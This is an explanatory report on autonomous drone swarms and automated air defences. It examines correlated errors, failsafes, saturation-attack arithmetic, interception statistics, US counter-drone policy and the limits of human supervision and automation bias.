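Voting can even make the group less accurate than its members. If each of five drones is wrong about 10 lorries in 100, they make 50 errors in total. If those errors fall three to a lorry, the majority will be wrong about 16 lorries. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that, in general, a majority vote can be wrong at most twice as often as the group's average member.

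Using different models helps less than their number suggests, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models, from eight families, that answer questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about three independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. A standard formula converts a correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent voters:

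equivalent voters = 5 / (1 + 4*r*)

Five identical copies, with a correlation of 1, count as one voter. Five models from the same family count as about 1.4 voters, and five from different families as only 1.6.

The same problem appears in language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

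Neither experiment tested drone software. The models all received the same picture or question, so drones that looked at an object from different sides could do better. But a swarm's manufacturer would have to measure how often its drones make the same mistake, because it can't work this out from the error rate of one drone.

### Unplanned behaviour and collisions

A swarm can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the rules each drone follows. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* reports that a small change in how strongly ten drones aligned with their neighbours could turn a loose, milling group into a flock flying in one direction. In simulation, this switch came at an alignment setting of about 0.05 to 0.075, but in outdoor flights it came at 0.1 to 0.2. A setting that produced a steady flock in simulation could therefore leave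 real drones near the point where the group switches between the two patterns.

Settings also depend on the size of the group. In simulation, 20 drones needed alignment about twice as strong as ten did to produce the same order. A swarm that loses half its members or gains new ones may behave differently even if its drones follow the same rules. Groups near the switch react most strongly to disturbances. The researchers see this as useful for avoiding an intruder, but it could make the group overreact to a false reading.

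Mathematical proofs can rule out some collisions, but only under certain conditions. The method in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* gives each drone a safety cell, a region where it can fly without hitting its neighbours. Collisions are impossible as long as every drone has a workable cell. Drones overlapped in five of 21,088 simulated runs.

Having many drones is no protection against a cause that affects them all, such as strong wind. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes a light show over Melbourne's harbour in July 2023 that lost 427 of its 500 drones. The drones flew pre-programmed routes as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they were not a swarm in the narrow sense. They met winds more than twice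 their published limit of 8 metres per second, drifted out of position and began to collide.

The drones' failsafes then sent most of them down into the water. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (2026) notes that existing failsafes can prevent many collisions but offer limited help when several drones fail at once.

### Safeguards and their costs

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator or the rest of the group. Wood and colleagues consider this a core concern for drones that carry weapons. Each option suits some situations and is dangerous in others:

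| Response to a lost link | When it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold position** | The link soon returns | The drone uses up its battery and may drift in strong wind |
| **Return to base** | The drone still has power and knows its position | Many drones may converge on one place |
| **Land at once** | The drone can no longer fly safely | There may be people or water below |
| **Continue the mission** | Planners expect the link to fail | Nobody can stop the drone |

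Drones in a group can also respond differently from one another. When the Melbourne ground station lost contact with most of its drones, some were holding position, some were returning and others were landing.

**Limits on area and time** still work without a link, because each drone can check its own position and clock. They restrict where and for how long a mistake can cause harm, but do not make the mistake less likely. They also reduce what the swarm can do. If a drone flies at 10 metres per second and needs five seconds to detect a boundary and stop, it needs a 50-metre margin inside the boundary, which takes up 19 per cent of a square area one kilometre wide. Errors in the drone's position estimate require a larger margin, and a short time limit can end a search before it is finished.

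A **quorum** is the minimum number of drones that must agree before the group acts. If all five drones in the earlier example had to agree, and their errors were independent, they would raise a false alarm for only one lorry in 100,000. But if each drone recognises a real tank 90 per cent of the time, all five would agree on only 59 per cent of tanks, whereas a simple majority would recognise 99 per cent. If the drones always make the same errors, requiring all five to agree does not reduce false alarms.

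A quorum can also stop two parts of a divided swarm from acting separately. If five drones split into groups of three and two, and any action needs three votes, only the larger group can act. This works only if the drones require a majority of the original five. If they count only the drones they can reach, each group may find a majority of its own. The drawback of a fixed quorum is that if only two of the five drones survive, they can never act.

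Pacheco and colleagues set their quorum at two-thirds. A higher quorum would let fewer than a third of the robots block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would let fewer than a third force through a false decision.

**Varied sensors** can, in principle, reduce shared errors more than varied models alone. For example, poor light affects an ordinary camera much more than a heat camera. But extra sensors add weight and cost, and developers have to test each combination of sensor and model. There are no public figures for how much varied sensors reduce false engagements by armed swarms.

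**A recall command** lets an operator stop the whole group, but only if the drones receive it. If 30 drones each missed 40 per cent of messages, as in the eight-drone radio tests described earlier, one recall message would reach about 18 of them. After five messages, each drone would have a 1 per cent chance of having missed them all, but there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one drone had. These figures assume that each loss is independent, whereas a drone behind a hill might miss every message.

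About 90 seconds after starting the show in Melbourne, the pilot ordered the drones to hold position. The first command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to receive it. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected. Within about a minute, the ground station had lost almost 400 of them.

Designers can make a swarm's permission to continue its mission expire unless the operator keeps renewing it. A lost link then stops the mission instead of leaving the operator unable to stop it. However, a harmless radio dropout can also end the mission, so armed forces that expect heavy interference may not want this safeguard.

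### Why so few errors are public

There appears to be no publicly documented false engagement by drones coordinating with one another. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the ten drones in the Chasiv Yar report a swarm, but there is no sign that they coordinated, and the reported dead were soldiers.

This is weak evidence that swarms are safe, partly because so few documented missions have used them. Even if the Ukrainian officer's hundred or so missions with Swarmer's software had included no false engagements, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate below about 3 per cent. Swarmer's much larger total could provide better evidence, but there is no public count of how many of those missions went wrong.

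Armed forces also do not appear to have any general duty to publish such errors. A unit whose drones hit the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines may never find out, and may have good reasons to keep quiet if it does. Civil aviation is more open. The ATSB published more than 50 pages on the Melbourne accident, including a detailed timeline from the ground station's recordings.

Investigators also need wreckage they can examine. On 6 July 2026, a single Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Specialists examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that they found a small commercial computer with object-recognition code that was unencrypted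 and still readable. There was no antenna, which suggests that the drone had no link to an operator. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, writes that the drone was aiming for propane tanks but hit a wall, killing people sheltering nearby.

That investigation was possible because the drone came down where Ukrainians could reach it and its computer survived. Ukraine also had an interest in publicising what it found in an enemy weapon. After a swarm attack, one wreck might not be enough to explain the failure, because the fatal error could have begun with a message from another drone. Investigators would need records from several drones with synchronised clocks to reconstruct what each one sent and received.

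Even complete records might not explain a swarm's decision. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be so unlike a person's that it is hard to review. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, adds that logs and reviews can demonstrate control on paper without supporting human judgement. To be useful, the records would have to let investigators replay the decision and test whether different information would have changed it.

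## What happens when mass drone attacks meet automated defences?

Drones can overwhelm a defence without coordinating if enough of them arrive at about the same time, because the defenders cannot fire at them all. Every second a person spends approving a shot leaves less time to fire at the rest. This is the main military argument for using automatic mode against drones, and a simple model can show how strong it is.

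### Sixty drones in 90 seconds

Suppose 60 drones attack a power station, all passing through the defenders' range in the same 90 seconds. The defence has four firing channels, so it can engage four targets at once. Each shot takes 8 seconds and hits 90 per cent of the time.

In automatic mode, each channel has time for 11 shots:

shots = 4 × 11 = 44

drones stopped = 44 × 0.9 ≈ 40

If a person takes 4 seconds to approve each shot, every shot takes 12 seconds and each channel has time for only seven:

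shots = 4 × 7 = 28

drones stopped = 28 × 0.9 ≈ 25

Requiring human approval raises the number of drones that get through from about 20 to about 35. Even in automatic mode, a third get through because four channels are too few for an attack of this size.

The result also depends on how people organise the approvals:

| Arrangement | Shots | Drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode | 44 | 40 |
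| Approval of each shot | 28 | 25 |
| One approval for the whole group | 40 | 36 |
| Approval of each shot, with seven channels | 49 | 44 |
| Approval of each shot, with 42 seconds' more warning | 44 | 40 |
| One person approving shots for all four channels | 20 | 18 |

A single approval for the whole group adds only one 4-second delay, so it keeps most of the benefit of automatic mode. The defenders would get the same result if they approved each channel's next target while its current shot was still under way. Having one person approve every shot is the worst arrangement, because that person can keep only two of the four channels busy. Adding channels would not help unless more people could approve shots.

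Timing matters even more. If the same 60 drones arrived over ten minutes, the defence would have time for 200 shots, even if each one needed approval, and would need only about 67. The staggered arrivals that Colonel Pavlenko described give defenders this kind of extra time, but the drones in a true swarm could coordinate to arrive together.

### Interceptor stocks, decoys and other aircraft

In the model, the defence never runs out of interceptors. With only 30, it would stop 27 drones in automatic mode and 25 if a person approved each shot, so speed would hardly matter. All 60 drones in the model are also armed. If 20 were decoys that the defenders could not recognise, about 13 of the 40 drones stopped in automatic mode would be decoys.

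Its most serious omission is other aircraft. Suppose five friendly or civilian aircraft are also within range, and the software mistakes one aircraft in 500 for a drone. Over 100 such attacks, automatic mode would fire at about one of these aircraft. It would also stop about 1,440 more drones than requiring a person to approve each shot would. Which mode is better depends on what the drones would hit and whether the person approving the shots would have recognised the aircraft. If that person sees only the software's label, requiring approval lets more drones through and may not save the aircraft. With group approval, someone who approves 61 tracks together can easily overlook the one that isn't a drone.

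Drones also make it harder to write good criteria. An ordinary Shahed flies at about 50 metres per second, much slower than the missiles that older guns were built to stop. A speed range wide enough to include it also includes helicopters and light aircraft. Commanders can close the airspace during an attack, but their own jets and helicopters may still be flying there to hunt drones.

CSIS cites the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait as an example of how hard it is to track aircraft in a sky full of drones, though a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot the jets down.

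### Interception rates in Ukraine and the Gulf

Attacks in 2026 were far larger than the one in the model. Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine in November, up to 707 in one attack, and Ukraine stopped 82 per cent, according to a monthly tally by Owl Insight (2026), *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*.

Ukraine's General Staff reports separate figures for the faster, jet-powered Shahed. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jet drones (77 per cent) and stopped 91 per cent of the slower ones, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). About 255 jet drones and 70 others got past the defences (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Jet drones were therefore a little under 60 per cent of the launches but nearly 80 per cent of the drones that got through.

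That fits the model, since faster drones leave less time to shoot. If the 60 drones flew three times as fast, the window would shrink to 30 seconds. Automatic mode would then stop about 11 drones, while requiring approval for each shot would stop about seven. But the two Ukrainian rates may not be comparable, because the rate for slower drones includes decoys and drones that Ukraine jammed, while the reports describe the jet drones as shot down.

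Russia's defence ministry says it shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November. It claimed 1,300 in one attack (Irish Examiner, *Russia says air defences intercepted 1,300 Ukrainian drones in aerial attack*, 2026) and 1,441 the following night. Russia does not publish how many drones it failed to stop, so outsiders cannot work out an interception rate.

The largest attack in the Iran war came on 1 March 2026, the first day of CSIS's count, when Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles at Gulf states. For the next week it launched between 190 and 392 drones and missiles a day. By 10 March, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 1,385 of them, or 94 per cent, according to defence ministry figures in *UAE intercepts 8 ballistic missiles, 26 drones on Tuesday*. Ninety drones had fallen inside the country, compared with two of the 262 ballistic missiles it had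 detected.

Later totals from the UAE are less useful because they probably count every detected drone as intercepted. The next day, Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept six ballistic missiles, seven cruise missiles, 39 drones* (2026) gave a total of 1,514 intercepted drones, which is exactly the previous day's number of detected drones plus the 39 in the new report.

Other estimates of interception rates in the Gulf are also high. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives rates of 80 to 90 per cent, but these came from the Gulf governments and the United States had not verified them. The governments may have counted drones that American forces shot down. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from a Washington think tank that promotes close defence ties between the United States and Israel, puts the rate above 90 per cent for missiles and drones together. It also found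 more than twice as many hits by drones as by missiles.

Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate their success, but even accurate totals would reveal little about saturation, because they don't show how many drones reached one place at once. If Russia's 707 drones had arrived evenly over a ten-hour night, Ukraine as a whole would have faced one every 51 seconds. Some small attacks had low interception rates. Ukraine stopped only 110 of 155 drones (71 per cent) in an attack that the news agency UNN (2026) reported on 27 November, and 27 places were hit. More than half of those drones were jet-powered. A day later, according to h.ua, Ukraine stopped 141 of 162 (87 per cent).

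The figures also don't separate automatic engagements from ones that a person approved, so they cannot show how many drones automatic mode stopped that people would have missed. To find out, researchers would need a log from a single battery with the time of each detection, approval and shot.

### What each shot costs

Interceptors can cost far more than the drones they destroy. War on the Rocks reports estimates that defenders spend 100 to 230 times as much as the attacker, which is roughly the ratio for firing one or two $4 million Patriot missiles at a $35,000 Shahed. But CSIS found that the United States and the Gulf states generally did not use Patriots against drones. The Gulf states used helicopters, other aircraft and short-range ground defences instead. Analysts cited in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* estimate that an interception costs about 20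 times as much as the drone, which is probably closer to normal practice.

Ukraine has reversed the cost ratio with interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. They typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and Ukrainian officials reported success rates above 60 per cent, according to CSIS. At $4,000 each and a 60 per cent success rate, stopping one drone costs about $6,700, not counting crews and radars, well below the price of a Shahed. Ukraine built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

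Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, argues that the right measure is "achieving operational success", not cost per round (Breaking Defense, *Iran's targeting of our THAAD/TPY-2 radars is a 'big freaking deal'*, 2026). A $4 million missile is indeed good value if it saves a radar worth many times more, but money cannot quickly replace a missile that takes years to build. By July 2026, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors left, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, which warned that shortages might force defenders to take more risks. For example, they might fire one interceptor at a missile instead of two, or use a less suitable type, as Israel did to save its Arrows.

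Cheap interceptors also make it easier to have a person approve each shot, because a defence that can afford many more channels and operators can still engage as many drones as a smaller automatic one.

### Interceptor drones, guns and lasers

A person usually approves an interceptor drone's chase, and software controls the final approach. Radar or microphones detect the attacker, an operator assigns an interceptor and a pilot flies it close. Automatic terminal guidance then recognises the target in the camera image and steers the interceptor into it, even if jamming cuts the pilot's link. If the software locks on to the wrong object after the link fails, the pilot cannot correct it.

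CSIS recommends that interceptors also share targeting data and divide the attackers among themselves. Such a defence would itself be a drone swarm, so one interceptor's mistaken report could mislead the others.

Automated guns fire on much the same basis as Phalanx, and in automatic mode they do so without a person approving each burst. Some smaller systems split the decision between a person and a computer. With the SMASH 2000L, a computerised rifle sight that American airmen used in training in May 2026, a person picks the target and pulls the trigger, and the computer releases the shot when it calculates that the shot will hit.

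A laser has to stay on the same drone for several seconds, so in the model each laser would count as one channel. It needs electricity instead of ammunition, but its beam can continue past the target and endanger aircraft, so someone has to check the airspace as well as the drone. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article, criticises an American counter-drone laser test that officials had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator.

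Manufacturers and armed forces rarely publish who approves each shot from these new defences in combat.

### The Pentagon's November 2026 guidance

Drones that fly over American bases usually come in small numbers, and many only take pictures. A person often has minutes to decide whether to stop them, so taking 4 seconds to approve a response makes little difference. The longer delays have come before any drone appears. The Debrief reported that a Pentagon inspector general had found that many bases lacked permission to use counter-drone systems, even when the equipment was available.

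On 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to speed up these permissions. Officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction mostly changed which lawyers receive completed legal reviews.

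The main changes date from the September version, which Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) summarised:

- If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it notifies the defence secretary's office.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

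These rules cover permission to buy and field equipment, not permission to fire. The September memo left the rules for operational use unchanged, and nothing in the published account suggests that the correction introduced automatic engagement.

*C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), summarises the December 2025 policy on who may stop a drone. The policy lets base commanders act beyond the fence line and counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. It deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria", so commanders must consider all the circumstances of each case and write procedures for their own bases. This makes the criteria more flexible, but the same drone might be a target at one base and not at another.

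Faster approval is reasonable for equipment that has already passed good tests. But officials now have to justify every refusal or delay, while the published accounts mention no similar duty to report an approval that turns out badly. The danger is that this gives an official who is unsure about a software update a reason to approve it. The ban on repeated safety reviews makes an exception for material changes, so whoever decides whether an update is material also decides whether it can be reviewed again.

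Civil aviation officials still have some influence over the use of counter-drone systems. On 9 November, five government departments announced an agreement on these systems, according to Vincent's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Under the agreement, the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it considers the precautions inadequate. One risk is that jamming a drone can disrupt the navigation and communications of passing airliners. The departments did not publish the agreement, so it isn't clear whether the FAA can stop a system from being used.

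### Could automated systems escalate a conflict?

General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said in September 2026 that the advantage in war will go to the side that can see, understand, decide and act first (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, 2026). If both sides seek that advantage, their systems could react to each other faster than anyone can follow. For example, if each system took ten seconds to respond to the other's last move, there could be 12 moves in the two minutes a duty officer might need to work out what was happening. People sometimes call such an exchange a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge within minutes.

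A defence that fires only at incoming objects cannot keep an automatic exchange of fire going. If it shoots down a drone, the attacker loses a machine, but no missile lands on the attacker's territory, so the attacker's own defence has nothing to fire at. Near a border, an interceptor might look like an incoming missile, but shooting it down would also end the exchange. For the fighting to spread automatically, at least one side would need a system that attacks launch sites, or drones that choose targets on the ground.

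This is a strong argument for keeping automatic mode to short-range defence, and American policy treats defence against saturation attacks as a special case. The argument for automatic mode is weaker for long-range missiles, which can mistakenly hit a crewed aircraft far from anything they are protecting. Leaders might take such a mistake for a deliberate attack, so it could start a war even if a person made the next decision. A system's purpose can also change. If a commander connects a defensive radar to weapons that automatically fire back at launchers, the combined system no longer fires only at incoming objects.

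A good defence can also encourage escalation of a slower kind. Iran and Russia responded to effective defences with larger or more varied attacks, but people made those decisions over weeks or months and had time to choose differently.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of one automated defence setting off an automatic counterattack by another. The thousands of interceptions in Ukraine and the Gulf are some evidence that shooting down drones does not by itself cause runaway escalation. But those countries were already under attack, so the evidence is weaker for a tense border in peacetime, where a single mistaken shot could matter much more.

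## Can people supervise systems this fast or this numerous?

Human supervision may not be enough to prevent mistaken shots, although armed forces often cite it in response to that worry. A missile defence crew may have too little time to judge even one target, and a swarm's operator may lose track of 100 drones even with an hour to spare.

### Six seconds to react

Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue of 28 air defence systems from public sources, such as manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry fact sheets, news reports and think-tank studies. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system reacts in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much a person can contribute. They also examined five shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft.

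Five of the close-in weapons (Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier and Pantsir-S1) reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's longer-range S-400 takes 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. A person checking 36 targets in ten seconds would have less than 0.3 seconds for each.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has in some situations become "meaningless". Operators cannot deliberate at these speeds, and decades of upgrades have moved more and more tasks to software, leaving people a role that is very small and very hard to perform. Bode and Watts argue that this happened gradually and without public debate, so armed forces now treat a minimal human role as normal.

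The six-second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how fast the machine can react, not how long the crew has. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. If the radar detects it at that distance, the crew could think for perhaps half a minute and still leave the system time to fire. If the radar first detects it at 3 kilometres, the missile arrives in ten seconds and the crew has almost no time. Many of the figures come from manufacturers, who have reason to advertise speed, and Bode and Watts call the catalogue indicative. The five shootdowns they describe are all failures, so these cases can show how supervision fails but not how often.

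Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons, has disagreed with Bode and Watts about particular systems. They quote a 2020 document in which the Campaign said that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and let a person override them. The word "meaningless" fits the operator's judgement of a single target in automatic mode better than the decision to switch that mode on.

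Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the power to abort an attack:

1. The operator understands how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
2. The operator understands the situation around the target.
3. The operator can question the system's output instead of simply trusting it.

More time would not be enough to meet these conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, but they had been trained to trust the software and had no data link to get more information about the jet.

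### Thirty-five years with Patriot

Hawley reports that after the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this. Watching a screen on which nothing happens is mentally tiring, and people do it badly over long periods. In the 2003 war, about 60 batteries faced nine missiles in 30 days, an average of one every 80 hours across all of them, so many crews must have spent the whole month waiting.

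Operators who only monitor a system lose the skills they need to take over from it. They also notice problems later and take longer to work out what is going on. Simulator training has limited value because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are also the hardest to simulate.

The Army made matters worse after the 1991 Gulf War by cutting training and staffing Patriot with less experienced crews. It seems to have assumed that a more automatic system needs less skilled operators, whereas Hawley thinks it usually needs more skilled ones. Training consisted largely of what the Army's investigators called "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out procedures but not to recognise when one did not fit. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control, because the crew will accept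 whatever the system proposes.

The Army later added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught crews to check the software's classifications. But as of 2017, it had not made the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

This is one insider's account of one system, and it includes no controlled comparison of well-trained and poorly trained crews. But Hawley set out the main warnings in a working paper in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, so they were not just hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

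Hawley would keep automatic mode. He accepts that a large missile attack would overwhelm people who approved each shot or kept interrupting the software. Trusting a system too little is also an error, and it can get people killed when the missiles are real. He wants crews to build trust through experience and adjust it to the situation, which is hard for people who rarely see the system fire.

### How many drones can one person handle?

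Researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". The usual estimate depends on two times. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with one drone, and neglect time is how long that drone can then work alone before it needs attention again:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a survey drone needs 10 seconds of instructions and then works alone for 50 seconds. One person can manage (50 + 10) / 10 = 6 drones, a number called the fan-out. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to find each drone on the screen and remember what it was doing, the interaction time rises to 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to four. If better software then lets each drone work alone for 10 minutes, the fan-out rises to (600 + 15) / 15 = 41.

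The formula assumes that drones need attention one at a time, but in practice several may need it at once. Suppose that each of 100 drones needs 30 seconds of help at random moments, once an hour on average. The operator is then busy for 50 minutes in every hour, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 75 seconds before the operator gets to a drone. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 750 metres in that time. With 60 drones, the average wait is only 15 seconds. An operator with a little time to spare may therefore already be supervising too many drones.

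The display also matters. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality "sandtable" for supervising drones, notes that many existing interfaces split information between camera feeds, status panels and flat maps. Operators therefore spend some of their time combining these views in their heads and working out which way each drone is facing before they can steer it.

Giving orders to the whole group avoids much of this work. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, reports that steering robots by hand produced the highest workload, and that workload could stay constant as a swarm grew if people used commands that did not address each robot separately. So there is no single maximum number of drones per person. An operator can send ten drones or a hundred to search a wood with one order, although checking what a hundred drones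 find is much more work.

### Workload in the OFFSET trials

The best field evidence comes from the OFFSET exercises, in which American teams flew and drove large groups of robots through mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the person commanding one of these swarms in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander gave orders by choosing a tactic, or "play", and could then adjust it slightly. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The researchers also estimated workload from objective measurements.

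In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but "just for a few minutes at a time", Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. The commander still completed the missions. ZME Science reports that overload often came from having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, and less from the number of robots.

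That is encouraging for routine work, but it also means commanders were most heavily loaded when the plan stopped fitting the situation. With armed drones, a few minutes would be long enough for a wrong attack. The study measured workload and mission success, so it does not show whether an overloaded commander would have noticed one vehicle choosing the wrong target.

A swarm described as run by one person can depend on several others. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET group that divided its people into five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not command the robots directly. The field operations officer was needed partly because of the short battery life and safety rules of a trial,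 so an army might manage without one. Even so, counting only the commander understates the ratio of people to robots.

### Laboratory experiments with swarms

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how an operator's workload changes when a swarm grows or shrinks. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

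When the swarm grew by two or four drones, participants generally reported a workload equal to or lower than that of people who had been watching the larger number all along. When it shrank by two, they tended to report a higher workload than the smaller number would normally cause, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. With changes of eight or more, the lingering effect faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Several participants described sudden increases as stressful or panic-inducing.

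An operator whose swarm has just lost two drones may therefore feel less relief than a designer would expect, and one who suddenly receives eight more may miss something. But the experiment was small and the participants were not trained operators. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could detect a missing drone by itself, and that a real supervisor would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

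*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured both how well people understood what a swarm was doing and how well they thought they understood it. Noticing what was happening and predicting what would happen next both played a key part in performance. Participants also improved with practice. A display can make people feel well informed without telling them what they need to know, so testers should ask operators factual questions as well as whether they feel in control. For example, they could ask which drones are about to leave the permitted area.

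### Do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the system gave no warning. Few experiments have studied either error in military settings.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how people respond to recommendations. In May 2025, they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. The cadets then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some cadets were told that its source had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way.

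The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn reported that experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

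| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the source was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when testing was still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, probably because they count changes differently. The comparison comes out much the same.)

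Changing an answer is not always a mistake, so the researchers also looked at the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice themselves. Members of the public followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 9 per cent of these trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to such errors and that military education may help prevent them.

Judging by the practice scores, skill may be a simpler explanation than education, though both are plausible. The public got 52 per cent right, barely better than chance, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice. The cadets had less need of it because they were better at the task. To separate skill from attitude, researchers would have to compare cadets and civilians who identify aircraft equally well.

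Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when it was labelled "well tested", even though the label did not make it more reliable in this experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random whatever participants heard about its source. Paying attention to test results is sensible in real life, but it means that a misleading claim about testing could do more damage among trained people than among the public, who mostly ignored the label.

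A 12-minute survey is also weak evidence of how a crew would perform at the end of a quiet night shift. It tested how people respond to wrong advice, not whether they notice a missing warning. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, improving a missile defence could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

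Kahn and colleagues give USS *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite error, distrusting a machine that is right. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. This overstates what Aegis did, because it could not identify an aircraft's type. But the crew did overlook correct altitude data from Aegis, so the incident still illustrates the error.

### Approval, veto or advance permission?

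A system that requires approval of each target and one that allows a veto can have the same person looking at the same screen, but if that person does not respond, the first holds fire and the second shoots. Suppose a defence detects 100 missiles and mistakes 5 friendly aircraft for missiles. The operator is too busy to respond to one in five tracks. When they do respond, they always recognise a real missile but catch only half of the software's mistakes.

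| | Missiles not engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | 20 | 2 |
| Veto | 0 | 3 |

In this example, requiring approval saves one aircraft and lets 20 missiles through, even before counting the time that approval takes. A veto is clearly better for a city under heavy attack. If there were 5 missiles and 100 mistaken tracks, requiring approval would let one missile through and save 20 aircraft. Neither arrangement helps with mistakes that the operator reviews but fails to recognise.

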